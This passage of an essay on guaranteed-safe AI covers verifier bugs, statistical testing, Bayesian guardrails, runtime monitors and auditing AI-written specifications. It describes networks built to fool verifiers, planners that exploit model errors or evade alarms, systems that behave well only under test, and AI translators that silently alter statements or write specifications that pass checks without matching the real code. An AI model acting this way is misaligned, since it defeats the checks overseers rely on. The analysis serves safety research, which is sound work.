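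(1/3)(2x/100) + (2/3)(0.5x/100) = x/100,

so V passes. From a start at 5, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 5%. (The exact figure is 1 in 32, about 3%.) The world model matters just as much here as it did for x′ = 0.5x. If the reading really doubles half the time, it will reach 100 sooner or later with probability 1.

Abate (2025) reports in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that recent work has extended these probability bounds to much more general temporal-logic specifications, including ones with no time limit. A 2025 result also gives conditions under which a suitable certificate must exist, so when those conditions hold, a failed search is due to the search method and not the system. Abate still sees an acute need for methods that scale. For that reason, some researchers now replace the solver with a statistical guarantee, but they then no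 longer have a proof that covers the whole region.

Researchers compare tools on small examples. One set in the 2025 international competition for neural-network verifiers contains safety certificates for nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. A power grid, which Ammann gives as an example of a system with a neural controller, has far more.

### When the checker is wrong

The solvers and neural-network verifiers that check neural certificates are large programs built for speed, and a bug in one can make it accept an invalid certificate.

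Rounding is one source of error. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, even though both the network and the verifier round.

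Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding error in a verified network. They dimmed photographs and images of digits until a verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the network's answer. They then made tiny random changes near the weakest point, looking for an image on which rounding would change the answer. They tested 64 images on five standard ways of computing the same network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found such an image, although the verifier had ruled it out. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger range of changes is not guaranteed to leave a wide enough safety margin.

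A verifier can allow for its own rounding and still be wrong about the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. The researchers misled every verifier they tested with these networks. A developer is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so the result matters most when the supplier of the network is untrusted, which is the case guaranteed-safe AI has to handle.

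Other errors are ordinary programming mistakes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier competition, which awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In the main track, the organisers counted 62 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, 55 of them from one tool. Some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another, and when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth for this, the count rose to 495. Some of the extra cases may be correct proofs of properties that hold by less than a millionth. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had no errors with or without the tolerance.

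The organisers of a verification competition usually don't know the right answer, so they catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in one set, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided this problem by planting the counterexamples themselves. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and robust answers nearby, and kept the 206 planted points that strong attacks failed to find. Any verifier that proves robustness around one of these points has a bug. They found bugs in three of the four verifiers they tested, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. On two of the networks, both gave false proofs for all ten planted cases in at least one of their settings.

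Both tools relied on the same software library, which gave wrong bounds whenever a network averaged small, overlapping patches of an image. The library treated each patch as starting where the last one ended. The developers have since fixed the bug. Before that, a user who ran both tools might have taken their agreement as confirmation, although both results came from the same faulty code.

Proof-assistant kernels are much smaller, but they have had bugs too. The developers of Coq, now called Rocq, keep a public list of errors that could let someone prove a false statement. In 2020, a group that included some of its developers put the average at about one a year. Many were unlikely to come up in ordinary work, but they are more worrying when a company trains an AI by rewarding every proof the kernel accepts, because the training could reinforce exploiting a bug.

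### Making the verifier show its work

One defence is to check the proof again with different software. Lean can export a proof in a plain format, and programmers have written separate checkers for that format in other languages. A false proof then has to pass all of them. As with Wheeler's second compiler, none of the checkers has to be perfect, provided that they don't share a bug.

Neural-network verifiers are harder to check because they traditionally output only a verdict. When a property fails, the verifier can supply a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it, but when the verdict is that the property holds, the user has to trust the verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a version of the verifier Marabou that also outputs a proof.

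The proof has the shape of a tree. Marabou splits the problem according to whether a neuron's total is negative, and in each case the neuron's equation becomes linear. It keeps splitting until the linear constraints in every branch contradict each other. For each branch, the proof gives a list of multipliers that exposes the contradiction. Suppose a branch contains

a ≤ 3,  b ≤ 4,  a + b ≥ 8.

Adding the first two gives a + b ≤ 7, which contradicts the third, so every multiplier is 1. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the branches cover all cases. It doesn't need the methods Marabou used to decide where to split.

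Thirty successive splits can give a tree more than a billion branches, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits could be exponential in the number of neurons. A counterexample is always short, but nobody knows whether a true property always has a short proof. If it did, the problem classes NP and coNP would be the same, which most computer scientists doubt. So for neural networks, checking a proof is not guaranteed to be easier than finding one. Researchers are trying to make proofs smaller by reasoning about a simplified network or, as in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), by cutting unnecessary parts.

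The checker can also have the same weakness as the verifier. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents an alternative written in Imandra, a language with its own theorem prover. Imandra lets the checker use exact arithmetic and lets its developers prove properties of the checker. This work led to what *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification. If the checker rejects one branch of a proof, the property may still be true, and another solver can redo just that branch.

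Even with an exact checker, the network that eventually runs still rounds its numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting those numbers to multiples of a fixed step, large enough that every computer rounds to the same result. Giacobbe and colleagues similarly avoid the problem by converting their certificates to integers. Using this approach on an ordinary vision network means changing the network before verifying it.

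Neural-network verifiers do not yet routinely produce proofs, and Kaulen and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal for the competition. Verifiers that output a probability bound are further behind, because *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* predicts that their proofs will need formal libraries for probability theory. For now, someone who relies on a neural-network verifier usually has to trust a large program. The proof checkers of a few hundred lines that Dalrymple and colleagues describe are for formal proofs of the kind that Lean or Metamath checks.

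### The objection that weights are intractable

In his talk, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also objected that the weights of a complex neural network are intractable, so nobody can prove useful things about the models that cause the most concern. The evidence supports him on direct proofs, which are hard even for networks much smaller than large language models, which have billions of weights. Zhou and colleagues used images of only 5 × 5 pixels. On their networks with three convolutional layers and with a 100-second limit, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved only about a fifth of the cases that had no planted counterexample.

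Steve Omohundro agrees that directly verifying such models is unlikely to be practical, but he argues that nobody has to verify them. The model can use any method of computation, as long as it outputs both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. A gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the solution take effect only if the check succeeds. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise write that the guarantee can hold even if the AI system remains uninterpretable.

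Suppose an AI plans how much power each of 40 generators should produce over the next hour. The specification says that supply must match demand and that no line may carry more than its limit. The plan is a list of 40 numbers, and a program can calculate the resulting flows and compare them with the limits. The calculation doesn't use the AI's weights. A careless or hostile AI could still propose a wasteful plan, or no plan, so the operators need a fallback. But if the program is correct and its model of the grid is sound, it will reject any plan that overloads a line.

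This is a good answer wherever people can state what makes an output safe. Even there, the gatekeeper has to reject a safe plan if the AI can't find a proof for it. The answer also assumes that the output is easier to reason about than the AI. If the output is another neural network, such as a controller that will run the grid for a year, the proof has to deal with that network's weights. Engineers can ask for a small controller with a certificate, but then they face the limits of the solvers again.

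The reply also doesn't cover a network that supplies the facts the check depends on, such as the camera network that overestimated the distance to the lorry. That network's weights are as intractable as the planner's, so people need other evidence of how often it is wrong and by how much.

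## Can statistics supply the trust that proof cannot?

Nobody can prove that a neural network judges distances correctly from camera images, but engineers can compare its estimates with measured distances and count how often it is wrong. This error rate might replace a proof for a detector, an image generator or a complete world model. Its reliability depends on how many cases the engineers tested and whether future cases resemble them.

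### Counting clean trials

The bound (1 − ε)^n from Dalrymple and colleagues, for a proof that covers n steps, also applies to a learned world model, provided that the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε whatever happened at earlier steps. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in a million. If each camera frame is one step, a car that takes 20 frames a second reaches 10,000 steps in a little over eight minutes.

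Tests usually measure an average error rate, which is weaker information. A model that is wrong on one frame in a million overall might be wrong on one in a hundred inside tunnels. Engineers who know only the average rate ε can use the cruder bound that the chance of at least one error in n steps is at most nε, which holds even if errors come in clusters. For 10,000 steps, this again gives at least a 99% chance of no errors if ε is one in a million, but no assurance if ε is one in 10,000.

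To see how much testing a small ε takes, suppose the true error rate is ε and the engineers run N independent trials. The chance that they see no errors is (1 − ε)^N. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower than ε, they need this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − ε)^N ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≈ 3/ε.

Showing that an error rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million independent trials without an error. If one error occurs, the test needs about 4.7 million trials. A camera records three million frames in 42 hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If frames count as independent only when they are a minute apart, the test takes almost six years of driving.

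Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. By the formula above, a million miles without a failure support that claim with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, they support a rate of at most three failures per million miles.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the amount of data. Ma and colleagues sample N starting states for a vehicle and let a verifier try to prove each one safe. If it succeeds for V of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

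V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

This relies on their assumption that the image generator comes close to every real image. For N = 2,000 and δ = 5%, the margin (the term after the minus sign) is three percentage points, so the bound is 97% even if the verifier proves every sampled state safe. The formula for clean trials gives 99.85% from the same data. Ma and colleagues' formula also handles samples in which some states fail, but its margin shrinks only with the square root of N, so a margin of one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion samples.

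Engineers could also skip the world model and test complete runs of the real system. If 299 independent runs of 10,000 steps all end safely, they can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such runs are safe. That again takes about three million steps, but the steps within a run no longer have to be independent. However, these runs provide evidence about only one controller. A well-tested world model could support proofs about a hundred controllers, provided its error rate stays the same when the controller changes.

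Redundancy could reduce the number of trials needed if the components fail independently. Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 cases take about 3,000 failure-free trials each to test, and with independent failures, both fail together only once in a million cases. Confirming that joint rate directly, without assuming independence, would take three million trials.

### Turning past errors into a margin

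When a network outputs a number, such as a distance, engineers need to know how large its errors may be. Conformal prediction is a standard method for turning past errors into a safety margin.

Suppose engineers have 999 photographs for which they measured the true distance to the vehicle ahead. They run the network on each one and sort its errors from smallest to largest. The 990th is 1.2 metres. If a new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The new error therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, so there is at least a 99% chance that the true distance is within a margin of 1.2 metres of the network's estimate. In general, with m test cases and an allowed failure rate a, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (m + 1)(1 − a) rounded up.

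This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to any black box. It requires only that the old and new cases be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probabilities. A gatekeeper could subtract 1.2 metres from every estimated gap before deciding whether the car can still stop.

The 99% is how often the error stays within the margin, and it doesn't limit how large the error can be in the other 1% of cases. The camera network in the earlier example, which put the lorry at 80 metres instead of 50, could have been producing one of those errors. The figure is also an average over conditions. If one photograph in 20 shows fog, the margin could hold every time in clear weather and only 80% of the time in fog, and still hold 99% of the time overall.

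Very small failure rates again take a lot of data. With 999 photographs, the strongest possible claim is 99.9%, using the largest error as the margin. Claiming a failure rate of one in a million takes 999,999 photographs. This is fewer than three million because the conformal guarantee averages over all the test sets the engineers might have drawn, while three million photographs give 95% confidence that the particular set they drew isn't misleading.

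### When a planner chooses the cases

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of future cases. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this can fail, for example if people drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. They think developers should expect conditions to shift, because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

A capable planner can cause a much larger shift even if nothing else changes. Suppose one in every 10,000 randomly drawn plans for a power grid is dangerous but passes as safe in the world model. If a planner searches a million such plans for the cheapest one that passes, the model will wrongly accept about 100 dangerous plans. Many of these leave out the spare capacity that safe plans need, so they are likely to be among the cheapest. The planner may then pick a dangerous plan almost every time, which would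 make the error rate close to 100% for the plans that operators carry out, even though it is one in 10,000 for random plans.

A planner that searches widely for a high score under a model can find mistakes in the model that raise the score, even if it has no intention to deceive. A stronger planner will find more of them. Engineers can retest the model on the plans the planner proposes, but the result applies only to that planner and may be out of date once the planner is improved. A system that can tell tests from real use could also behave well only in the tests, and then even millions of clean trials would be little evidence of how it behaves in deployment.

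This also weakens the case for reusing one world model for many controllers. A proof covers every plan within the model, however the planner found it. But the model's real-world error rate was estimated from particular situations, and a highly optimised controller may bring about very different ones.

### Giving the most worried theory a veto

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound on risk that doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories about the world, each equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority could outvote that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest of its members' risk estimates, the true risk can't exceed that estimate.

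In practice, some theories are much more plausible than others. A Bayesian system gives each theory a starting weight, called its prior, then raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicts the data to get a posterior weight. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose ignores theories with very low posterior weights and blocks an action if it is unsafe under any remaining theory.

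Let p be the prior weight of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight never rises on average as data come in, which makes it a supermartingale, like the certificates for random systems. The posterior weight therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δp.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined weight can't exceed 1, so every theory with a weight of at least α stays. If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at every step, and

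true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory on the list.

The data don't have to be independent, and conditions may change, because each theory describes the whole sequence of observations. For the easier case of independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that uses a single cautious theory. This bound holds once there are enough data, but the result does not specify how much is enough.

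The guarantee depends above all on p being greater than zero, which means the true theory must be among those the system considers. Suppose every theory about a power grid treats line failures as independent, but a storm can bring down three lines at once. All the theories may then greatly underestimate the risk of a blackout, and adopting the highest estimate won't fix that. Assuming that the true theory is included plays the same role as requiring a sound world model to include everything that can really happen.

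Even if the true theory is included, nobody knows its prior weight p, because nobody knows which theory is true. Suppose the prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A true theory that takes 30 bits would have a prior weight of about one in a billion. For 95% confidence, the guardrail would then have to take into account theories with posterior weights as low as one in 20 billion, and some of those will predict disaster from almost any action.

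Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a gambling game with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible yes-or-no features, and its average payout is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers are the most dangerous. An agent gets up to 25 pulls and learns about the hidden list from the payouts. The 1,024 possible lists have equal prior weights, so the assumption about the prior holds by construction.

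Over 10,000 games for each setting, the results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averages the risk over all the theories. But a 95% guarantee with 1,024 lists requires α to be below about one in 20,000, which is so close to 0 that the guardrail would reject almost every action.

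Small risks also added up in the game. A guardrail that used the true list still let the machine explode often when it allowed a 10% risk per pull. If every pull carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 93%. To keep the risk for the whole game to 1%, the guardrail could allow only 0.04% per pull.

One difficulty is that recorded harm can differ from actual harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor registers it. As long as the sensor works, no data can distinguish them. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. It can then reject an action that would lead to sensor tampering for the first time, provided the true theory counts tampering as harmful. A system that kept only one theory might choose the wrong one.

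### Trusting the network that does the estimating

Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for realistic sets of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate it. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues left open how to correct for that network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimates.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a network, called Scientist AI. It would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. The paper argues that the network would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its estimates would move closer to the exact Bayesian ones.

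*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for part of this plan. It examines whether training could accidentally produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. Two features of the training are meant to prevent this. First, the training data record most human text as "someone claimed X" and not as "X", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Second, the training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

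The argument groups predictors by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. But in practice nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none would not establish it.

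They expect a tiny R because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The caution is needed because neural networks tend to make the same mistake on similar inputs. A network that underestimates the danger of flattery in one conversation may well do so in thousands, and then the chance of all 10,000 misjudgements might be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000.

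In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio argues that predictors with goals of their own take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. Rarity alone is weak evidence that training will avoid them, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare and training still produces them. The 2026 paper therefore compares dangerous predictors only with others that score equally well. Its argument then depends on the claim that no training signal favours the dangerous ones.

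The 2024 result relates the true risk to an exact Bayesian calculation, assuming that the prior includes the truth. The 2026 theorem concerns how a network might depart from that calculation. It also measures danger by the exact Bayesian estimate, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. The accompanying argument for accuracy still requires at least one of the candidate models to be correct, although the candidates include computer programs of any length.

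The new argument doesn't solve the problem of the planner that searches for mistakes, because Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their guarantee. Their bound covers which predictor training produces, but not what another AI can find once that predictor is in use. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, nevertheless recommends Scientist AI as a guardrail for frontier systems, where such a search is most likely. It also describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee" and proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

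### Leaving room for ignorance

Engineers can also use a less precise world model. Ammann proposes models that give probabilities for some quantities and only bounds for others. A model might predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees but not its exact value, and that prediction can be correct even if nobody understands everything that affects the temperature. When the bounds are on the probabilities themselves, researchers call this imprecise probability, and a guarantee has to hold for every probability within the bounds.

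Suppose a grid has a blackout only if a line fails while demand is above 1,050 megawatts. In a precise model, the chance of a line failure is 0.1% and the chance of such high demand is 10%, and the two are independent, so the risk of a blackout is 0.01%. A more cautious model allows any failure probability from 0.1% to 0.5% and any demand between 900 and 1,100 megawatts. In its worst case, demand is high whenever a line fails, and the risk is 0.5%. This bound is 50 times higher than the first estimate, but it doesn't depend on the demand forecast or on assuming independence.

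The same approach helps with people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person in the world model and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. If the set is wide enough, the model will seldom be wrong, which lowers ε. Someone still has to establish that the set is wide enough, for example by measuring errors as in conformal prediction.

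Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations of this kind can be tight enough to be useful. He was answering a post in which Ammann argued that a model must be accurate but need not be exact, and that AI tools will make it much easier to build such models for complicated systems.

Traffic provides examples for both sides. Suppose a car and the lorry ahead are both travelling at 20 metres per second, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the model limits the lorry's braking to 8 metres per second squared, a car that reacts instantly needs a gap of 15 metres. If the model allows the lorry to stop dead, the car needs 40 metres. Both models are useful, but no gap is enough if the model allows oncoming drivers to do anything, so engineers have to rule out some behaviour that occasionally happens.

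A guard that blocks every unsafe action may have to block some safe ones too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for guards that filter the output of language models. A program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm exists that decides which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not establish how often this would happen with outputs that people want. The paper also notes that blocking can create risks, as when a grid's gatekeeper refuses a switching operation that would have prevented a blackout.

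### Monitors and backup controllers

The value of the runtime monitor that Ammann recommends depends on how often it catches an error in the world model in time for a backup controller to take over. Suppose the world model has a 0.0001 chance of being wrong at each step, the monitor catches 99% of these errors in time, and the backup then succeeds 99.9% of the time. The chance of an error that neither of them deals with is

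0.0001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000011

per step. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of avoiding such an error rises from 37% to about 99%, counting a safe handover as a success. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless therefore doesn't apply here, since the proof alone guarantees only the 37%.

The monitor needs testing too. To be 95% confident that it catches 99% of model errors, engineers must see it catch about 300 in a row. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps, collecting 300 errors takes about three million steps, as many as they would need to test for an error rate of one in a million. They can save time by causing errors deliberately, such as by covering a lens or wetting a sensor, but they must then assume that real errors look like the ones they staged.

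Models that state firm limits have a practical advantage because monitors can detect their errors most quickly. If a model rules out temperatures above 50 degrees, a single accurate reading of 51 shows that it is wrong. A wrong probability takes much longer to detect. If a model puts the chance of a fault at 1% per step and the true chance is 2%, a monitor needs about 770 observations on average before the evidence favours the true figure by 20 to 1. An accident could easily happen before then.

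False alarms also matter, because a monitor that raises one in every 10,000 frames would hand control of the car to the backup about every eight minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the main controller would be dangerous in a moving car, so the backup has to bring the system to a safe state. They suggest giving it a more limited specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. A backup that only has to stop at the roadside doesn't need to predict the next hour of traffic. It still has to locate the roadside, though, and a dirty lens can disable both controllers if they rely on the same camera.

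Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period and shutting it down, or moving it to a safe mode, unless a new check succeeds. Shorter periods make each proof easier. With a 0.0001 chance of error per step, the bound for 100 steps is 99%. But 100 such periods in a row bring it back to 37% unless the check at each renewal can detect that the model has gone wrong. The engineers therefore also have to compare the model with what has happened since the last approval, because proving the policy safe again in the same faulty model would not reveal the fault.

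A capable planner makes monitoring harder for the same reason it makes testing harder. If it searches for plans that score well and never trigger an alarm, it may find some with harmful effects that the sensors don't measure. Engineers can reduce this danger by limiting the planner to a small set of actions whose effects they understand, which leaves it fewer mistakes to find.

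## Can people check the specifications on which everything rests?

When AI agents write the proofs, people mainly have to judge what the proofs are about. In the May 2026 thesis for Safeguarded AI, Ammann writes that trust then concentrates "into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme funds tools meant to help people state their goals, write models and specifications with AI, and audit the results by exposing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If these tools work, Ammann expects that a small team could audit the output of a much larger fleet of AI agents.

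How well a team can check a specification depends on what the team has to read. A one-line rule is far easier to check than a simulation of a power station, a 20,000-line specification written by an AI, or a formula in which a neural network's output determines what counts as a pedestrian.

### Short rules

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof, which runs to 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader can find out what it proves by reading only the statement, which takes about a line, and the definitions of its symbols. The symbols stand for whole numbers, sums and powers, so there is little to get wrong.

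Other short statements are more treacherous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included.) With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", three possible translations are:

- K is not empty → ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x)
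- ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x)
- K is not empty → ∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x)

Only the first statement is right. The second is false because it omits the condition that K is not empty, and an empty set contains no x. The third swaps "there is" and "for every". It is true of any function, since x can be y, and it has nothing to do with maxima. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

The swapped version is more dangerous than the one with the missing condition because it is too weak rather than false. A prover gets stuck on a false statement, and somebody will probably look into why, but it can prove a statement that is too weak without any sign that something is wrong.

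A reader can check a short rule by asking whether it allows extreme cases, such as an empty set or a lift that never moves. This takes minutes, but someone has to do it. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. This happened in a field where readers could compare each file with the intended statement in the paper.

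### Models written as programs

A world model written as a program takes longer to check, because the reader has to judge every cause and effect in it. Suppose a flood station has two pumps. The model gives each pump a 1 in 100 chance of failing on any day and treats the failures as independent, so it puts the chance that both fail at 1 in 10,000. In reality, the pumps share a power supply and fail only when it does, so both fail on 1 day in 100. A reviewer who compares the model with the maintenance log could still miss the error, because the failure rate for each pump is correct.

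An engineer who reads the program can notice that it samples the two pump failures independently and ask what the pumps have in common. A trained simulator has no such line of code to question. The engineer can also cut the power in the model and at the station and compare the results. Even a readable model doesn't help anyone spot a cause they have never heard of, such as a faulty software update that reaches both pumps on the same night.

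A specification can also look right because it is familiar. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test by the team behind SysMoBench, a benchmark for AI-written models of software. The team asked Claude to model how Etcd, a database that runs on several servers at once, implements Raft, a standard protocol for keeping such servers in agreement. Claude produced essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. An expert on Raft would have recognised every line and might well have approved it. Across leading AI models, the specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

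For software, Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the program on the same automatically generated inputs and comparing the outputs. This cannot prove that the two are equivalent, but it catches some translation mistakes with little effort. The method works only if engineers can run the real system as often as they like. The operators of a flood station have a log of past failures and can stage a few power cuts, but they can't test the station in a million storms.

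### What went wrong in systems that people had verified

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which came with a machine-checked proof. All three keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
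|---|---|
| The protocols that the proofs covered | 0 |
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 |
| Tools around the verifier | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |

The absence of protocol bugs in the systems with proofs is impressive, because the search lasted more than eight months and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. A single year of bug reports for four deployed systems without proofs included 12 protocol bugs.

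Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the network or the disk. Verdi, for instance, was written on the assumption that one read from the network always delivers a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. The faulty components were usually a few hundred lines long, a tiny share of the trusted base, which suggests that reviewers should start where verified code meets everything else. An earlier test of 11 compilers, which Fonseca and colleagues cite, found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of them were in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, and these also lay outside the parts that the proof covered.

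Experts who could all read IronFleet's specification disagreed about what it should contain after one of the two specification bugs was found. A client that gets no reply will often resend its request, so a server needs to recognise duplicates, or a customer might pay twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the consistency property they had set out to prove did not, as they understood it, include handling duplicates.

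The seL4 kernel's list of assumptions shows how much a careful written account can help. It includes one that seL4's developers know to be false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel, but the model leaves out timing. An attacker might therefore learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, without contradicting the proof. The developers also write that readers have to trust them to have found all the necessary conditions on how the kernel itself uses memory, because the proof checker does not enforce completeness. A customer can act on items like these, for example by keeping secrets off a machine that strangers share.

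Ammann cites a more practical test, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In it, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. So a trusted base that skilled people have examined closely can be good enough for demanding uses, even if some of its assumptions are imperfect. But experts spent years on those specifications, and AI systems now write specifications in minutes.

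### How often AI-written specifications miss the intent

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures how well AI systems translate mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of one AI agent's translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning. Human reviewers traced 23.8 points of that 29.5-point gap to translation errors. Across the eight systems studied, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 points. The newest systems do better. For two of them, a further review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 statements that failed the check.

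Some of the errors arise because AI systems usually revise a draft in response to the proof assistant's error messages. This feedback is useful, but a translator can make a statement acceptable by changing what it means. In the same study, nearly half of the statements that the feedback rescued had the wrong meaning. *LeanSide* (2026), which tests a system that helps students with proofs, gives an example. A student forgot to transpose a matrix, so the product in the proof made no sense. Lean cannot express such a product, and the AI translator added the missing transpose without flagging it, which made the formal step correct although the student's was wrong. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones.

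*FaithformBench* (2026) detects this kind of silent correction automatically. It altered valid reasoning steps to make them wrong, then had eight AI systems formalise them. If a proof assistant can prove the formal version of a wrong step, the system must have changed the step's meaning. All four systems trained specially for formalisation did this often, while general-purpose models did it much less. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the problem was worst in the systems that were best at formalising correct statements. The mistranslated algebra with the impossible x comes from this benchmark.

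An AI that corrects mistakes while translating a safety specification is a hazard. If a manager's rule contains a mistake, the engineers need to see it, because correcting it for them may hide a misunderstanding that also affects the design.

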